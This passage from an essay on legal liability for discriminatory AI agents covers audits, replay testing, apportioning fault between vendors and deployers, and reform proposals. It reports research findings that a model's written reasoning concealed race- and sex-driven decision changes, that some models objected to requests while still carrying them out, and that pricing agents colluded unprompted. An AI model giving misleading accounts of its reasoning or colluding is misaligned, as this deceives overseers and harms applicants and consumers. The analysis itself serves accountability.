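Name-swap audits are attractive partly because they need no data on real applicants' race or sex. The auditor instead chooses names that suggest a race or sex. An outside group can run these audits without the employer's help if the system accepts fictional applicants.

A name-swap audit cannot detect the standard case of disparate impact. Changing a candidate's name does not change their commute, so the recruiting agent that favoured short commutes would make the same decision and pass the audit, even though its ratio of selection rates remained 0.60. Morla and colleagues accept this limit and say that their test does not replace an audit of a deployer's real decisions.

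Counting real outcomes requires data on who belongs to which group, and the plaintiffs in the Workday case lack that data for age. Tests of pricing agents can lack it too. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) deliberately left out features that identify customers, but warned that groups of similar customers can match protected groups in real markets.

Agents that act for buyers could eliminate the data needed to prove discrimination. In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a shopping agent that pays with a single-use card and collects parcels from a locker. A shop that doesn't know who the buyer is cannot charge her more because of her race. But if harm occurs anyway, she has no record of how the shop treated other groups and may lack enough facts to start a lawsuit. They add that the people who most need this protection may be least able to afford it. The problem is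 less severe for jobs and loans, because an employer or lender eventually has to know who the applicant is.

### Stated reasons

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of these cases. Anyone who read only that reasoning would have concluded that the model had judged the candidates on their merits.

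An agent's stated reasons are therefore more useful for proving discrimination than for disproving it. A written statement that the agent rejected someone for being too old is strong evidence for the plaintiff, but a statement that the candidate lacked experience does little to clear the deployer. The log also has to record what the agent did, since Bonás and colleagues found models that objected to a request while carrying it out.

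Experts can test an agent's stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. If the stated reason for rejecting a woman is that she needed two more years of experience, they can add two years to her file and run it again. If the agent still rejects her in almost every run, the explanation was at best incomplete. If it now invites her, experience mattered, but something else may have mattered too. For example, the agent might have invited a man without the extra two years. To find out, the experts must also run the original file with a man's name.

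### Dividing the cause among model, instructions, tools and data

A vendor may supply the model while the deployer writes the instructions, connects the tools and provides the data. Experiments show that each of these choices can change the result. Replacing a system prompt that asked for ethical care with a neutral one raised the rate of harmful actions in *Lumen-bench* from 2.8% to 13.6%. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) compared two prompts for pricing agents. Neither told the agents to collude, but both led to prices above the competitive level, and the prompt that stressed long-run profit led to much higher prices than the other.

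Other results suggest that outcomes can depend on the model or on the information it receives. In simulated bargaining between buyers and sellers, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that the model's provider predicted which side gained more reliably than the model's capability did. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found prices ranging from competitive to nearly monopolistic, depending on how the agents were set up, including how much they could see of past and rival prices. Neither study compared protected groups, but they show that neither the company supplying a model nor the company deploying it can safely assume the other caused an outcome that nobody requested.

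To trace the cause, experts need a chain of records running from the source data through each inference and decision to the action and its effects, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this "decision–action lineage". With these records, experts can replay the case, replacing one component at a time.

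The test can be affordable. Four components with two versions each make 16 combinations, and running each combination 1,600 times under each of two names takes 51,200 runs. Morla and colleagues paid about $2.20 for 1,080 calls to Haiku. At that price, the test would cost roughly $100 if each run took one call, and $10,000 if each took 100.

The results may still not show how to divide the blame. Suppose the gap is 8 points when a certain model is told to accept only the top 10% of candidates, but disappears if either the instruction is loosened or a different model is used. The vendor and the deployer can then each say that the other was responsible. Averaging over the order in which experts add the two features, as in the Colorado example, would assign half of the gap to each company, which is a reasonable convention but not one that a replay can prove correct.

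Tools can create the same difficulty. If a database lists applicants alphabetically and the agent favours the first few, people with surnames early in the alphabet will do better. Those surnames are more common in some ethnic groups than in others. Neither the alphabetical order nor the agent's preference would cause this disparity alone.

### Whether algorithms make disparities easier to expose

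Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that disparate-impact law fits algorithms better than it fits people. An algorithm is consistent, because it applies the same criteria to everyone, and replicable, because experts can run it again under controlled conditions. It is also "flat", meaning that it is a single process rather than a mixture of rules, moods and office culture. A plaintiff does not have to know how the algorithm works internally, because disparate-impact claims are based on outcomes, and a human manager's reasoning is hidden too.

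Kim and Eisler's best example is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together. Thousands of managers had made decisions in different ways, so the women could not point to a common practice. If one algorithm had made those decisions, the algorithm would have been the common practice. Kim and Eisler note that Judge Lin called Workday's recommendation system a "unified policy", though Workday now argues that its features are separate systems.

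Successful lawsuits are reportedly rare because applicants lack information. In one of the few cases to produce a payment, the EEOC obtained $365,000 from iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected applicants because of their age. The software used an explicit age rule, which is much easier to prove than a preference a model has learned.

The comparison with people is convincing, because nobody can ask a manager to judge the same CV 1,600 times or to forget a candidate's name and start again. A language model's answers vary from run to run, but Kim and Eisler reply that its average behaviour is stable. That reply is fair for a fixed model with fixed instructions, but weaker for an agent whose memory changes after every candidate, unless the deployer saved the agent's state each time.

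Replaying a long task is also harder than replaying one decision. Suppose an agent sent a candidate a curt email and she never replied. When experts replay the task with her name changed, the agent sends a friendly email instead. There is no record of how she would have answered that one, so the experts have to invent a reply, and the rest of the replay depends on it. They can compare the two emails with confidence, but not the final hiring decisions.

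Madigan and colleagues found bias in groups of models that testing each model separately would have missed. An agent may also combine parts from several companies, so testing each part may miss bias in the whole. This need not defeat a claim, since Title VII treats a process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated. But it is harder to decide which company caused the disparity.

Kim and Eisler also expect that a company that cannot explain its model will struggle to prove business necessity. But a sound validation study might satisfy a court even if nobody knows how the agent made its choices.

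Kim and Eisler propose supplying the missing information by letting testers sue, requiring companies to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to audit. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a tester who had received false information about available housing to sue even though she never meant to rent. Kim and Eisler would extend this right to testers who send fictional profiles to algorithms. This should work for software that only reads CVs, but an agent that looks candidates up online or contacts their referees may discover that the candidates do not exist. A tester who changes only names would also miss the preference for short commutes.

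Outcome reports would reveal that preference because they count real people. Kim and Eisler would model them on the workforce reports that many employers already file with the EEOC. Those employers would therefore have some of the necessary data on race and sex for the people they hired, but often not for those they rejected.

The proposed audit right would cover aggregate results but not source code or trade secrets. A regulator could use those results to find a disparity, but not to learn whether the model, the instructions or a note in the agent's memory had caused it. To identify the cause, the regulator would need the power to make the vendor and the deployer work together to rerun the agent with only one of these changed.

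## Proposals for who should answer

Even when experts can trace a disparity to an agent's model, its instructions or a note in its memory, a court still has to order a person or company to pay, because software is not a legal person and owns nothing. Scholars have proposed several ways to attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people behind it. Many of their examples concern other harms, such as defamation or copyright infringement, so applying the proposals to discrimination often takes an extra step.

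### Software as an instrument of its user

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* recognizes only persons as legal agents, so an AI agent cannot be one, even if its work closely resembles a recruiter's. A comment in the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions unexpectedly. On this view, a rejection by an employer's AI recruiting agent is the employer's own act.

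British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told Moffatt to apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page saying the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused the discount.

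Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

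McKeen (2024) points out in *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* that the Moffatt decision carries limited weight because the tribunal hears only claims of up to C$5,000. The decision also rests on negligent misrepresentation rather than agency law, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. Rivers inferred this without evidence of how the airline had built or tested the chatbot. Moffatt could prove the chatbot's mistake with a screenshot, but someone whom an AI agent rejects unfairly usually can't tell from the rejection alone that it was unfair.

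Treating software as an instrument works well for disparate impact claims, because Title VII already holds employers responsible for the practices they use. It works badly for claims that require a discriminatory motive, since an instrument has none. It also does not make the vendor liable, so Mobley has to argue that Workday is itself the employers' legal agent.

Some scholars would instead make AI systems legal persons that carry their own insurance. The danger is that companies would shift blame onto an entity whose only money came from them. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent*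 (2026) that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to someone without deciding that the system is a person. The main proposals take this approach.

### Objective standards for agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) suggests two ways to deal with an AI program's lack of intent. A court could presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it could hold the people who design, train and use the program to a standard such as reasonable care, whatever they intended.

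Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. People might stop criticizing politicians, for example, if they could lose a lawsuit over an honest mistake. A program has no freedom to protect, so this reason for leniency does not apply to it. They add that people generally should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent.

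That principle is useful in discrimination law. Suppose a manager rejected Black applicants for years out of prejudice, which is disparate treatment, and the employer then trains an agent on those decisions. The agent may keep rejecting similar applicants, but a court may find no motive behind its decisions. Ayres and Balkin's approach would prevent the employer from escaping liability for that reason.

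Presuming intent from foreseeable consequences goes too far, however. Once an employer knows that its recruiting agent invites Black candidates at 60% of the white rate, the same result next month is foreseeable, so a court would presume that the agent intended it. Under *Feeney*, a human recruiter who knew about the same effect and merely accepted it would not have intended it. The presumption would therefore hold software to a stricter standard than people for the same preference for short commutes. It would also turn a disparate-impact case into a disparate-treatment case, where business necessity is not a defense.

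A reasonable-care standard suits these cases better. It would require the employer to look for the disparity and consider alternatives, and courts would not have to pretend that anyone wanted to exclude Black candidates.

### Inferring fault from how the system works

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang look for evidence of human fault in three features of an AI system. Its goal is evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of foresight, and its safeguards are evidence of care. If the recruiting agent had logged a warning that favouring short commutes would exclude Black applicants, the vendor could hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

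Mukherjee and Chang then map the causes as a graph. Each person, company and AI agent is a node, and arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a description and a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light. The AI agent cannot be liable, so its node only links human choices to the harm. The recruiting agent would have one arrow from the vendor, which chose the inputs, and another from the employer, which set the goal. The vendor's arrow would be heavy if the vendor knew that commuting distance was a proxy for race and kept it anyway.

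Mukherjee and Chang apply the method to SafeRent's tenant scores. The arrow for SafeRent, the vendor, is important because its model allegedly ignored the guaranteed income from housing vouchers, although the risk of a racial disparity was foreseeable. The landlord has a separate arrow for choosing the tool. They cite the settlement's limits on scoring voucher holders as evidence that a better design was feasible. But the limits show only that SafeRent could stop scoring these applicants, not that it could score them fairly.

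The graph can show that both companies contributed, but a court still has to decide whether the landlord's later choices protect the vendor from liability, as they did in the CoreLogic case.

In the hiring example, Mukherjee and Chang argue that federal guidance and the EEOC's brief had put Workday on notice of the risk. They also say its software scores candidates by their resemblance to people who succeeded in the past, which can reproduce old biases. Workday disputes a similar allegation in the lawsuit, so this part of their analysis is unproven. Employers would have their own duty to investigate the tool before adopting it.

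A system's goal is unconvincing evidence of intent when the discrimination is unintended. An instruction to fill posts cheaply shows that the employer wanted to save money, not that it wanted to exclude anyone. Mukherjee and Chang accept that a broad goal may point only to recklessness or negligence. A disparate-impact claim does not require fault, so the method would be more useful for dividing liability, for instance under Colorado's new act. Even then, two experts could reasonably disagree about whether to rate an arrow moderate or heavy.

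### When nobody can trace the cause

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, consider what should happen when the source of an agent's behaviour can't be traced. An agent's behaviour is partly random and can change as it interacts with users. In their example, a hiring agent becomes discriminatory as it adapts, and it may be impossible to say whether the bias came from the training data, the employer's settings or the adaptation itself. No employee chose the result, and the employer may have had too little control to be vicariously liable. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that employers are already liable for disparate impact from algorithms, so the gap in liability is narrower here than in other areas of law.

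One proposal is to stop trying to separate human from machine causes. Responsibility would instead depend on the outcome and on who could best have controlled the risk beforehand. In high-impact fields, this could mean strict liability for developers and broader liability for deployers, with a reduction for companies that assessed the risks, tested the system and monitored it. For widespread but smaller harms, the proposal is no-fault compensation similar to the US scheme for vaccine injuries.

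In the recruiting example, about eight of the 700 rejected Black candidates would have got jobs without the preference for short commutes, but it may be impossible to identify them. If each job was worth $40,000, a fund could avoid this problem by dividing $320,000 equally among all 700, or about $457 each. The eight would receive far too little and the others more than they had lost, but there might be no compensation at all in a lawsuit that required identifying the eight.

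Unlike a vaccine injury, disparate impact depends on a comparison between groups, so a fund would need rules about which disparities deserve compensation. The fund would also do little to prevent disparities unless companies with worse records paid more into it.

Causes may also be easier to trace than *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* suggests, provided the deployer has saved what experts need to replay the agent's decisions. In that paper, Mukherjee and Chang argue that logs cannot be used to separate contributions that have repeatedly shaped one another. Their argument is plausible for an agent that has adapted over months, but much less so for a fixed model that ranks CVs.

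### Strict and vicarious liability for deployers

A simpler rule would make the deployer pay for its agent's wrongs, as employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites proposals of this kind by Anat Lior and by Samir Chopra and Laurence White. The applicant would not have to prove the deployer was careless. The rule is attractive because the deployer benefits from the agent, decides how much to delegate to it, and can demand better software from the vendor.

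However, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, vicarious liability applies only if the employee has committed a wrong. A court would therefore have to find that the AI agent's conduct was wrongful. This is fairly easy when a delivery robot runs someone over, but harder when an agent ranks people by commuting distance, because whether that is unlawful depends on its effects and on the employer's justification.

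A rule that made employers pay for every disparity would be too strict. An employer could owe as much for using an accurate and necessary test as for using an arbitrary one, so its safest response would be to equalize results between groups. The Office of Legal Counsel says disparate-impact law already creates this pressure. A more sensible rule would keep the business necessity defence but reject the excuse that the employer had been careful or did not know how the agent worked.

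Title VII already treats employers roughly that way. The main change would be to the remedy, if the new rule allowed compensation for distress or other losses that Title VII excludes in disparate-impact cases.

### A duty to test, with a safe harbour

Companies could instead have specific duties and some protection if they perform them. Omri Rachum-Twaig, whose work *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* discusses, proposed that courts presume negligence if a company fails in duties such as monitoring an AI-based robot and patching its faults. A company that performed these duties would be in a safe harbour, where the presumption would not apply.

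*Operational Agency* includes a looser version. A developer could defend its design by showing that it followed published standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Mukherjee and Chang accept that this would not be conclusive, because an entire industry can be careless. They cite a 1932 case in which the court held that common practice did not excuse the failure to carry working radios on tugboats.

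The best argument for a duty to test is that it creates evidence applicants cannot produce themselves. The safe harbour also makes it less risky for a company to record bad results. But a company might run only the tests the rule names. A name-swap test alone would miss the preference for short commutes, so the duty should also require companies to count real outcomes by group.

Protection should also depend on how the company responded. An employer that found a large disparity and an easy way to reduce it, but changed nothing, should not benefit from having tested.

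Even a well-drafted safe harbour would leave people without compensation if careful tests missed the disparity that harmed them. It would be better as protection against extra damages than as a complete defence, so that applicants could still seek back pay or a change of practice.

### Agents built to obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when users order or reward those actions. The law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is feasible because language models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so programmers do not have to translate each rule into code.

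People would still have to make the duties effective. One model rule would make anyone who deploys an agent that is not law-following strictly liable, and another would require developers to take reasonable care to make their agents law-following. In high-stakes settings, especially government, an agent would have to pass a test before anyone could deploy it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that liability after the event is too weak where violations are hard to detect, causation is hard to prove or the defendant cannot pay. The first two problems are common in discrimination cases.

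A law-following agent should refuse an instruction to show only male candidates. The preference for short commutes is much harder to catch, because no single rejection is obviously illegal and the disparity appears only across many decisions about people whose race the agent may not know. The agent would also have to judge business necessity, which courts and federal officials disagree about. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws agents should follow and when private businesses should have to use law-following agents. They prioritize constitutional law and the central parts of criminal and tort law.

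A more modest design could still help. Before using commuting distance, the agent could ask the employer for evidence that distance predicts who will stay. Or it could refuse to start until someone had arranged to monitor its results by race.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest extending negligence liability to purely financial losses when an AI agent acts unlawfully. That would remove a barrier that usually keeps lost wages out of product liability claims.

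### The recruiting agent under each proposal

Suppose a vendor built the recruiting agent to consider commuting distance, an employer told it to hire cheaply, and neither company compared its results by race. The table applies each proposal to this case. The strict liability row assumes that the business necessity defence still applies, and the law-following row assumes that the duty covers discrimination law.

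| Proposal | Who pays | What applicants must prove | Remaining defence | Vendor's incentive | Employer's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective standard of care | Any company that was careless | Reasonable care would have prevented their loss | Reasonable care | Test the design | Supervise the agent |
| Operational Agency | Each company according to its contribution | An unlawful disparity, and fault where the claim requires it | Unforeseeable harm or reasonable safeguards | Document risks and safeguards | Investigate before buying |
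| Fluid Agency | Vendor and employer, or a fund | A qualifying disparity and a loss, but not which component caused it | Good testing and monitoring reduce the bill | Control risks before release | Monitor results |
| Strict liability for the deployer | Employer | The agent caused a disparity | Business necessity | Improve the product if customers demand it | Demand better software or delegate less |
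| Duty to test | Any company that missed a required test | The missed test and a resulting loss | Tests completed and results acted on | Test before sale | Count outcomes by group |
| Law-following design | Employer, and the vendor if careless | The agent was not law-following and caused a loss | The agent met the required standard | Build in checks and refusals | Buy agents that pass |

The employer's failure to compare results would matter most under the duty to test. Under strict liability, the employer could still win if it proved that the jobs required people who would stay and that commuting distance predicted this well enough. But applicants could respond by pointing to the less discriminatory version of the agent, if the new rule kept Title VII's provision on less discriminatory alternatives.

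### Over-deterrence and small deployers

Liability can discourage companies from using AI agents even when the agents would discriminate less than people. Suppose unlawful discrimination by human managers costs applicants $400,000 a year, and applicants have a 10% chance of proving it. The employer's expected liability is $40,000. An agent would cut the losses to $200,000, but its records would raise the chance of proof to 50%. The employer's expected liability would then be $100,000, so it would save money by keeping the managers.

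Applying the same legal rule to managers and agents would not remove this incentive, because it comes from a difference in how easily applicants can prove their case. Courts could reduce damages for employers that show an agent improved on the previous process. To show that, employers would have to measure what their managers had been doing, which would be useful in itself.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang respond to concerns about innovation by arguing that uncertainty discourages companies more than clear standards do. This argument supports a duty to carry out specific tests better than it supports their own graph, because under the graph a company cannot know before trial how heavily a court will weigh its choices.

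Small employers may be unable to test an agent properly even if they want to. If an employer has only 20 candidates in each group, even the recruiting agent's 0.60 ratio could be due to chance. Fifty such employers together would have 1,000 candidates in each group, and chance would then be an implausible explanation for the same ratio. The vendor is the obvious company to combine their results, provided the employers use the agent in similar ways and supply data on race.

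A fair rule would therefore put most of the duty to test on the vendor. A small employer could be responsible for reporting its results, following the vendor's instructions and acting on warnings. It should do more if it adds its own criteria, because the vendor's tests would not cover them. Small vendors and open-source projects would also struggle with the cost of testing. Mukherjee and Chang suggest helping them with standardized safety tools and supervised trials (regulatory sandboxes).

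### Insurance and indemnity contracts

Mukherjee and Chang expect clearer standards to help insurers price the risks of AI. An insurer could inspect an agent's goal, warnings and safeguards, then charge less for a well-tested system or refuse to cover a bad one. Cyber insurance already works partly this way, although insurers have struggled to learn which security measures reduce losses most.

Insuring AI agents is harder because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 500 employers, each with a 1% chance of causing $320,000 in losses in a year. It might charge each employer $3,200 and collect $1.6 million, enough to cover the expected five claims. But if all 500 use the same faulty agent, they could claim $160 million in the same year. The insurer would have to limit how many customers of one vendor it covered, or hold much more money in reserve.

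The liability rule also affects whether insurance is available. Policies commonly exclude intentional wrongs, so a court that presumed intent, as Ayres and Balkin propose, might make it harder for victims to collect from a small employer. A finding of negligence would be less likely to do so.

Companies can also move the cost with an indemnity, a promise by one to reimburse the other. Under strict liability for deployers, a promise by the vendor would usefully pass the cost of a bad design to the company that could fix it. A promise by the deployer could leave a small employer paying for a model it had no way to inspect. Colorado's new act restricts such promises.

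An indemnity is worth only as much as the company that gives it can pay. Suppose a start-up vendor with $2 million in assets promised to reimburse 500 employers, and the same fault cost each of them $320,000. The vendor's assets, split equally, would cover at most $4,000 of each employer's loss. Employers should ask for proof of insurance as well as an indemnity. If the law let applicants claim directly against the vendor's insurer, they could recover some compensation even if both the vendor and the employer became insolvent.
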